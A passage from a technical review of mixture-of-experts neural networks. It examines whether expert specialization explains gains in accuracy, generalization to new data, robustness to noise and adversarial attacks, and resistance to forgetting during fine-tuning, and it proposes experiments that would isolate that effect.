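Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion, each with and without GatePro. At the end of this stage, the smaller model scored 1.3 points higher with GatePro on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the larger model scored 1.0 point higher. After a further stage of training, GatePro raised the average over six benchmarks from 51.9% to 52.6% in the smaller model and from 64.0% to 64.9% in the larger. They also trained OLMoE on 400 billion tokens, and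 GatePro raised its average score by 0.7 points.

Another experiment varied how long a 14-billion-parameter model used GatePro. Longer use generally went with higher final scores. On MMLU, the scores ranged from 61.4% to 63.4%, and the run that used GatePro throughout scored highest. This pattern is less likely to be noise than a single one-point difference.

The GatePro result still doesn't point to specialization as the cause of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues measured diversity by the angles between router rows, which GatePro also uses to choose which experts compete, rather than by the experts' outputs. GatePro also brought experts into use sooner than the balancing loss alone, taking about half as many steps in layer 7. Training more experts early could explain part of the benefit, especially in the smaller model, where GatePro's lead on MMLU-Pro shrank from 2.8 points after 100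 billion tokens to 1.3 after 500 billion.

### Gains without specialization

Zuo and colleagues' THOR performed well at translation even though its training penalized disagreement between experts. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that separating experts is what helps, because pulling them together should then hurt. The penalty may have helped by reducing overfitting. Some penalties that push experts apart may have helped for the same reason, particularly in fine-tuning on 6,000 examples.

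Two other results described earlier don't fit a simple rule that more specialization is better. Roller and colleagues' models did worse when similar tokens were sent to the same expert. In Li and colleagues' models, shared experts could improve prediction even while making the choice of routed expert matter less.

The broadest null result comes from a companion study summarized in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. The study compared five routing designs over 15 runs with three random seeds. The designs differed in whether a token passed through the experts once or several times per layer, whether parts of the router shared weights, and whether scores were cosines or dot products. Their perplexities differed by less than one point, according to a statistical test for equivalence.

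A one-point margin is wide here, about 3% of the models' perplexities of around 33. SimBal lowered perplexity by less than that, as did Hu and colleagues' losses, so the test would miss effects of the size these papers report. The checkpoints in the later study had perplexities of 32.76 with a linear router and 33.93 and 34.62 with two cosine routers, a spread of nearly two points, though these checkpoints may not all belong to the five designs.

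The comparison also varied the routing method rather than how specialized the experts were. If all five designs led to equally specialized experts, we would expect equal quality even if specialization were essential. The blocking experiments showed that individual experts in these models did have distinct effects. The result is therefore evidence that several routing designs are about equally good, but it doesn't show whether any of them would be as good with interchangeable experts.

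### An experiment that would isolate specialization

The existing experiments change a loss and compare two scores. Attributing a difference in scores to specialization would require an experiment that varies specialization over a range while holding the loss's other effects as steady as possible.

One could test whether specialization improves performance by pre-training the same model with different strengths of a penalty on similar expert outputs, including negative strengths that make the outputs more similar. Every run should use the same z-loss and the same load-balancing method, applied over the same batch size. The penalty should use cosine similarity, so that it does not depend on the length of the outputs. The layer should also rescale its combined output to a fixed length. Otherwise, the penalty would also reduce the size of the layer's contribution, because perpendicular outputs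 add up to a shorter vector than parallel ones. For six equally weighted outputs of equal length, the perpendicular sum is 41% as long as the parallel sum.

The runs would also need a sham penalty as a control, such as one on the similarity between one expert's output on a token and another expert's output on a different, randomly chosen token. This would put similar pressure on the weights without specifically penalizing experts for similar outputs on the same input. If the sham helped just as much, the benefit would come from regularization or from removing a direction that all outputs share. Each version, including the baseline, should have its own learning rate and balancing weight, tuned with equal effort.

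Specialization then has to be measured with a metric that no run optimized. The substitution and removal tests described earlier would work if they were run with their controls and separately for several kinds of text. Mutual information between experts and text would show whether the router had also changed. A run with a fixed random lookup table for routing would help separate the benefit of consistent routing from the benefit of sorting text meaningfully.

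If specialization causes the improvement, performance should vary with measured specialization, whichever method produced it. SimBal and loss-free balancing are a good first comparison because they reach almost the same perplexity but may differ in output similarity. Some overlap in what experts do is useful, so performance could peak at a moderate penalty, and comparing only two penalty strengths could suggest either that specialization helps or that it hurts.

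Such an experiment does not have to be very large. In Hu and colleagues' 1.1-billion-parameter models, changing the random seed changed perplexity by only 0.01 to 0.02, so three runs of each version could detect a difference of about 0.05, or 0.4%. Fine-tuning is less suitable for the main test because the experts are already trained, and training on one benchmark at a time gives them only one kind of text to divide.

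## Generalization to new data and robustness

Most of the scores in the previous section came from text or tasks much like the training data. Specialization could have a different effect elsewhere, because a specialist is only useful if the router recognizes the inputs that suit it, and unfamiliar inputs are harder to place. There are four separate questions:

- How large is a model's error on new data of the same kind as its training data?
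- How large is it on data of a new kind, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs?
- How much does the error grow when random noise or a deliberate attack alters the input?
- If training continues on a narrow task, how well does the model learn it, and how much else does it forget?

Many studies of generalization and robustness in mixture-of-experts models compare them with dense models. The two kinds of model usually differ in total parameters, computation per input and whether they have a router, so the comparison can't show that specialization caused any difference in the results. Showing that requires comparing at least two mixture-of-experts models whose experts are specialized to different degrees.

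### How sparse activation can filter noise

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) analyzes a linear problem in which the right division of work among experts is known in advance. The input features fall into $k$ blocks. Each example has nonzero features in only one block, and the target is a weighted sum of those features. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is then added to every feature, including those in the blocks that were zero. A dense estimator fits a single set of weights to all the features. The sparse estimator has one expert per block and a router that always picks the right one. Both have the same total number of weights.

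The simplest case shows why the experts help. Suppose each block is one feature with mean zero and variance $s^2$, all blocks are equally common, and the target is the active feature itself. If the dense estimator puts weight $w$ on every feature, its expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 s^2 + k\,w^2\sigma^2$$

The first term is signal lost by choosing a weight below 1, and the second is noise from all $k$ features. An expert reads only its own feature, so its error is the same expression with $k=1$. With the best choice of $w$ in each case, the errors are

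$$\text{dense: } \frac{k\,s^2\sigma^2}{s^2+k\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \text{sparse: } \frac{s^2\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

With eight blocks, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the dense error is 0.44 and the sparse error is 0.09. Without noise, both errors are zero. Sun and colleagues prove that the sparse error never exceeds the dense error, whatever the sizes and frequencies of the blocks.

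The sparse estimator's advantage can shrink when the noise is stronger at test time than in training. A dense estimator trained with noise on all $k$ features learns small weights, so extra noise affects it less. In the simple case, the sparse estimator is more accurate at every level of extra noise only if the signal variance $s^2$ is at least $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma^2$. Sun and colleagues give a signal variance above $4\sigma^2$ as sufficient, which is right for up to 16 equally common blocks but not for 64. This matters little in practice. With 64 blocks and a signal variance of $5\sigma^2$, the dense estimator becomes more accurate only when the noise variance is nearly 12 times its training value, and by then both do worse than always guessing zero.

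The assumptions matter more. The dense estimator is linear, so it can't notice which block is active and ignore the others. A nonlinear dense network could learn to do that, and then it would be filtering noise without any experts. (Sun and colleagues also tried small nonlinear networks on synthetic data, and the versions with experts still held up better.)

The theory also assumes perfect routing. The paper justifies this by treating the router as a classifier trained on labels that identify the correct expert for each example. Such labels exist when someone splits a finished dense network into experts, but not when a language model learns its experts and router together. Even the best possible router would also make mistakes if the noise were strong.

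The theorem compares a dense model with experts that are perfect specialists from the start, so it does not cover experts that are somewhat more or less specialized.

The experiments in the paper have the same limit. In one, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a small language model, T5-small, and added strong noise to the activations. On three tasks, the classifier with experts lost 7.7% to 8.6% of its performance, while the dense classifiers lost 9.3% to 12.4%. On the fourth, sorting news stories by topic, the classifier with experts lost the most (7.8%, compared with 3.9% to 6.0% for the dense ones). In another experiment, the researchers blurred the boundaries between blocks in synthetic data, and the sparse estimator kept a lead of 9 to 10 points throughout. But an oracle always gave it the right block, and choosing the block is a large part of the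 problem.

The biggest test used ImageNet photographs with added noise. A vision transformer with expert layers scored 84.8% on clean images and 59.7% under the heaviest noise, while a dense one scored 84.3% and 46.6%. The model with experts used 37% as many active parameters, but it received images 384 pixels across rather than 224, and the two models had different training recipes. The 13-point gap under the heaviest noise is hard to dismiss, but the experiment provides no evidence linking it to specialization.

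### When misrouting cancels the benefit

Suppose a model has two experts, one for code and one for prose. Each has error $a$ on its own inputs and a larger error $b$ on the other's. A generalist that processes everything has error $g$, somewhere in between. If the router sends a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs to the wrong expert, the specialists' average error is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b$$

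This exceeds $g$ once

$$\varepsilon > \frac{g-a}{b-a}$$

Suppose $a$ is 2%, $b$ is 40% and $g$ is 5%. The threshold is then 3/38, or 7.9%. A router that sends 10% of inputs to the wrong specialist exceeds it, so the system makes more errors than the generalist, even though each specialist makes less than half as many errors as the generalist on the inputs it specializes in. With less specialized experts, where $a$ is 3% and $b$ is 15%, the threshold rises to 16.7%.

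| Inputs sent to the wrong expert | Strong specialists | Mild specialists | Generalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 3% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

The strong specialists are best when the misrouting rate is below 3.8%, the mild ones between 3.8% and 16.7%, and the generalist above 16.7%. So if the router makes more mistakes on unfamiliar data, the same training change could lower a model's error on familiar data and raise it on unfamiliar data.

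In the eight-block example, an expert that is given the wrong input receives only noise, and its error is 1.08. If misrouting is random, the sparse estimator loses its advantage when the router is wrong more than 36% of the time. Sun and colleagues analyze a worse case, in which a strong signal from another block contaminates the input and causes the router to select that block's expert. They find that the dense estimator can then do better than the sparse one, and they describe the same trade-off, in which specialists excel when routing is correct but do harm when it isn't.

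The threshold depends on $b$, which should be the error on the inputs that the router actually misroutes. These are probably not typical, because a router is most likely to misroute inputs near the boundary between two experts, and both experts may handle those tolerably well. Language models also reduce the harm from misrouting by running several experts per token and adding their output to a hidden state that already contains most of the information.

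#### Router confidence on scrambled text

It is hard to measure whether a language model's routing gets worse on unfamiliar input, because there is no known correct routing to compare it with. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick instead measured the router's confidence, using its highest softmax probability. This probability fell when they shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 passages of web text.

In their explanation, training aligns the router with the directions in which ordinary hidden states vary. Hidden states from scrambled text lie less along those directions, so the experts' scores are closer together. They checked reversed text and found the weaker alignment they expected.

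Closer scores mean that a small disturbance can change the selection, which is a reason to expect more misrouting. But the router may still pick a suitable expert when scores are close, and the experiment didn't measure whether other experts would have predicted the text better. Scrambled text is also an extreme case, and a new dialect or an unfamiliar programming language might leave the scores far apart. The experiment didn't vary how specialized the models were.

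### Attacks on models with expert layers

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a change to the pixels, too small for people to notice, that makes the classifier wrong. Expert layers add a possible weak point because a tiny change in the input can change which expert processes it.

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, worked out when this is dangerous. Take two experts with outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$, router rows $r_1$ and $r_2$, and softmax weights $p$ and $1-p$. As the input changes, the weight $p$ changes with gradient $p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$, so the router adds

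$$p(1-p)\,(f_1-f_2)\,(r_1-r_2)$$

to the gradient of the output. This vanishes when the router is sure of its choice. At the boundary, where $p$ is one half, its size is $\tfrac14\,|f_1-f_2|\,\lVert r_1-r_2\rVert$. Experts that disagree there make the output change quickly. (In a layer that runs only the top expert, the output jumps.) Experts that differ far from the boundary and agree at it cause no such trouble, so specialization in itself is not the problem.

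They also found a possible benefit when they analyzed linear experts. If the data fall into $E$ groups lying in perpendicular subspaces, and each group has its own expert, each expert can be less sensitive to its input than a single dense model by a factor of up to $\sqrt{E}$. When the groups overlap, the advantage can disappear or reverse. In the paper's example of a reversal, two groups have opposite inputs and the same targets, so the dense model's weights cancel to zero. This makes the model completely insensitive to its input, but useless for predicting the targets.

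The experiments compared a vision transformer with a version that had 32 experts in every other block and used two of them for each image patch. The version with experts had a lower error on clean ImageNet images (17.8%, compared with 19.3%), and its error stayed lower over a wide range of attack strengths, even though the attacks changed many routing decisions. Under the strongest attack, the measure of routing change reached about 0.5 in one layer.

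Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts are similar near the boundary. This is plausible, but their measure is one minus the overlap between the old and new pairs of experts, so replacing just one expert in a pair gives 0.67. A value of 0.5 could mean that only the second expert changed for three quarters of patches, and that expert may contribute little to the output. Running both experts on the same boundary patches would test the inference directly.

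Increasing the number of experts, up to 16, improved robustness on the pre-training data, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet, all models with more than two experts were about equally robust. Adding experts changed the number of parameters along with whatever the experts learned, so this comparison doesn't test specialization either.

#### Adversarial training and single experts

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks throughout training so that it learns to resist them. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ResNets (a family of convolutional image networks) with expert layers, using a dataset of small images in 100 classes. One expert layer in the deepest stage of the network gave the most consistent gains in robustness. Without adversarial training, the experts helped little or not at all.

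The study comes closer to varying specialization than Puigcerver and colleagues' does, because it compared two balancing losses, the auxiliary loss from *Switch Transformers* and an entropy loss that rewards high entropy in the average router weights. With eight experts, routing under the auxiliary loss collapsed onto a few experts in both ordinary and adversarial training. The entropy loss kept several experts active and produced the more robust model in nearly all configurations.

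Pavlitska and colleagues then switched off the router and sent every image through one fixed expert. In the models trained with the entropy loss, no single expert matched the full model, as expected if the experts had divided the work. So here the model that divided the work better was also more robust. But more of its experts had been properly trained, and that alone could explain the result.

In three of the five versions trained with the auxiliary loss, some single experts were more robust under attack than the full model that contained them. These experts reached roughly 22% to 25% accuracy, up to 7.5 points above an ordinary ResNet. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that collapse concentrated more of the adversarial training on the heavily used experts.

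This can't be the whole explanation, because if nearly every image goes to one expert, fixing that expert should give nearly the same accuracy as the full model. The fixed expert can have a large advantage only if the full model would have sent some images to other experts. The attack may succeed partly by diverting images to weaker experts, which it can't do once the expert is fixed. The comparison also needs a fresh attack on each fixed expert, since images designed to fool the full model would be easier for a single expert to resist.

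More experts did not keep helping. Robustness improved up to about eight and then declined, probably because each expert received too few images.

### New images of the same kind

The cleanest comparison on data like the training set found little difference between dense and mixture-of-experts heads. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (Rokah, Veress and colleagues, 2026) compares three parameter-matched classifier heads on the same ResNet-18. One head was dense, one ran all eight of its experts on every image, and one ran two of eight. All three fitted the training images perfectly, and their accuracies on new images were 87.9%, 88.2% and 88.2%, respectively.

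Most experts in both mixtures handled mainly one or two of the ten classes, while one or two handled many. Routing was clearly specialized, but the gain was only 0.3 to 0.4 points, which could be noise because each design has a single score. The heads also contain only about 2% of the network's parameters, so the experts had little room to improve the result. The study doesn't include a mixture with the same number of parameters and less specialized experts.

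Rokah and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, since some researchers expect flatter solutions to generalize better. On test images, the mixture that ran all its experts had the sharpest curvature and the highest accuracy, so flatter curvature didn't predict better generalization in this comparison. Larger changes to the weights raised the loss faster in both mixtures than in the dense model. They attribute this to images switching experts.

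### Images of a new kind

Domain generalization tests hold back one kind of image from training. PACS, for example, which is part of the DomainBed collection of such tests, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on three of these and is tested on the fourth.

Experts could help a model generalize if they specialize in something that carries over to new data. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners*, argue that objects have parts that remain when the style of an image changes. A cartoon elephant may not be gray, but it still has a trunk. Recognizing it involves rules of the form "if this patch shows an ear, apply this filter", and a router with experts is a natural way to implement them.

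GMoE adds experts to two late blocks of a small vision transformer. It beat the original dense model on all five main datasets, raising accuracy from 86.2% to 88.1% on PACS and from 42.0% to 48.5% on photographs of wild animals taken at new locations. On bird pictures in four styles, its router sent similar body parts, such as both legs, to the same expert. This kind of division should transfer to a new style.

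But GMoE also has about 12 million more parameters than the dense model's 22 million, and the study didn't test a version with the same experts but a less meaningful division of inputs among them. One of the study's headline numbers, a 42.3% average improvement over a ResNet, is also misleading. Both models were trained on paintings alone and tested on five other kinds of image. The figure averages relative gains and depends heavily on crude doodles, where accuracy rose from 2.2% to 5.3%. GMoE's accuracy was about half a percentage point higher than the dense transformer's on the new kinds of image and 0.3 points higher on new paintings.

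#### A diversity loss, with and without its companions

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, varied how different the experts were. They reason that a visual cue may be reliable in some domains but not in others, so forcing a model to use only cues that work in every domain discards useful information. Instead, they argue, each expert should look for cues shared by the domains it serves.

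They add four losses to the usual classification loss. An alignment loss makes an expert's features for a class similar across the domains it serves. A confidence loss pushes the router towards one expert per image, a balancing loss spreads images over experts, and a diversity loss penalizes correlation between the experts' outputs. On PACS, using different combinations of these gave:

| Losses added to classification | Accuracy | Average cosine between experts' outputs |
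| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.1% | not reported |
| Alignment only | 88.6% | 0.39 |
| All but diversity | 88.8% | 0.36 |
| All but balancing | 88.8% | 0.00 |
| All but confidence | 87.1% | 0.00 |
| All but alignment | 86.9% | 0.00 |
| All four | 90.9% | 0.00 |

Adding the diversity loss to the other three losses raised accuracy by 2.1 points, which is the direct evidence in favor of specialization. But the experts' outputs were equally dissimilar in the best and worst models, so dissimilarity alone was not enough for good accuracy. Without the alignment loss, training for confident, balanced and diverse experts did worse than adding no losses.

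The load figures make even the 2.1 points hard to interpret. With all four losses, the standard deviation of the six experts' average loads was 0.36, which is possible only if one expert carried at least four fifths of the load. Without the diversity loss it was 0.12, so the busiest expert carried at most 44%. With the diversity loss, then, the experts' outputs were very different, but the router hardly used most of the experts. If these figures are right, the gain can't have come mainly from a better division of work, and the full method benefits from some other interaction between the losses.

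Forcing experts apart had no consistent effect on performance in a comparison of two methods, GMoE and OMoE. OMoE forces expert outputs to be perpendicular during training. On a dataset of household objects, its experts' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.92 for GMoE, whose experts were nearly redundant. OMoE's accuracy on that dataset was 73.2%, compared with GMoE's 73.5%, and it was 1.1 points behind on average over four datasets. On a separate set of wildlife pictures from cameras not seen in training, OMoE was 1.3 points ahead on a score that weights all species equally.

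#### Growing new experts

*How Many Experts Are Enough?* (Park and Park, 2025) describes MASS, a method that adds an expert when an existing one seems overloaded. MASS checks for a surge in the size of the expert's gradients, together with updates in a direction unlike its current weights. When both occur, it copies the expert and penalizes similarity between the router rows of the original and the copy.

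On synthetic sequences built from known entities and properties, MASS routed different entities, and different properties, much more differently than ordinary training did. Its prediction error was equal to or lower than that of the best ordinary models with a similar number of experts. On four DomainBed datasets, however, its average accuracy was 72.8%, the same as GMoE's with six experts. MASS was ahead on two of the datasets and behind on the other two.

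The synthetic test measured routing specialization on a familiar kind of data, while the image test measured accuracy on a new kind. Park and Park don't report the same routing measure for the image models, so the tie could mean that specialization didn't help or that MASS didn't increase it in those models. MASS also changes the number of experts and lets uncertain inputs use more of them.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

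Early mixture-of-experts language models were disappointing after fine-tuning. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that, after fine-tuning, sparse models tended to do worse on reasoning tasks and better on knowledge-dependent tasks than dense models with the same pre-training perplexity. It also cites work from 2021 that found sparse models worse at predicting text from new domains.

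*ST-MoE* (2022) treated the problem as one of generalization, because a sparse model has many parameters that it can use to memorize a small training set. One response was to update only some of the parameters. The developers also found that sparse and dense models need different fine-tuning settings, and the review warns that settings tuned for a dense model can hide a sparse model's advantage. Poor settings may therefore account for some of the early disappointing results. All of this evidence compares sparse models with dense ones, so specialization may have had no effect on the results.

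There is a reason to expect specialization to help with forgetting. If fine-tuning on legal text used only legal experts, the experts for everything else would receive no tokens and stay as they were. But a narrow task also uses experts that serve many subjects, and training can overwrite what those experts do for the rest. Attention layers change as well, whatever the router does. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) identifies them as one source of the problem. ("Catastrophic forgetting" is the rapid loss of old abilities during training on new data.)

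Mixing in old data to preserve old abilities protects some experts more than others. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) explains this for unlearning, where developers train a model to forget certain data and add a second loss to preserve the rest. Suppose two experts each process 10% of the tokens to be forgotten, but the first also processes 10% of the retained tokens and the second only 1%. The pressure to forget is equal, but the second expert gets a tenth of the protection. Multiplying the protective loss by ten would make up for this, but it would also give the first expert ten times as much protection as before, which may stop it from forgetting.

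The expert that specializes in the material to be forgotten is poorly protected. That makes it a good target for unlearning, but unlearning may also damage whatever it contributed to that 1% of retained tokens. The same arithmetic should apply to ordinary fine-tuning with some old data mixed in. This argument is about gradients and doesn't show how much ability a model loses in practice.

In *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce DES-MoE, a method that uses existing specialization to limit forgetting. During fine-tuning, it tracks which experts go with which domain, applies each domain's gradients only to that domain's experts, and gradually freezes the parameters that aren't specialized. It also trains the router to stay close to its original behavior. As the number of domains rose from two to six, DES-MoE reduced forgetting by 89% compared with fine-tuning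 all the parameters. It performed as well as fine-tuning a separate model for each domain.

Freezing almost any large part of a model reduces forgetting, so the right control would freeze the same number of experts, chosen at random. If that reduced forgetting just as much, the match between experts and domains wouldn't matter. Another test would be to apply DES-MoE to two models whose experts were specialized to different degrees before fine-tuning.

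### Which findings concern specialization

The table sorts the evidence by what it shows about specialization, not by whether mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones, so many favorable results count as unclear. An asterisk marks experiments that changed how the experts differed or divided the work, though each also changed something else.

| Question | Helps | Harms | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
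| New data of the same kind | Noise theory, with correct routing | Misrouting above the threshold (theory) | Rokah and colleagues' classifier heads; MASS on synthetic sequences* |
| Data of a new kind | Diversity loss alongside the other three losses* | Confidence, balancing and diversity losses without alignment* | GMoE; OMoE*; MASS on images; router confidence |
| Noise and attacks | Entropy loss in adversarial training*; noise theory, with correct routing | Experts that disagree at a routing boundary (theory) | Noisy ImageNet pictures; attacks on vision transformers |
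| Fine-tuning | None | Weak protection for experts that rarely see retained data (argument from gradients) | DES-MoE; early comparisons of sparse and dense models |
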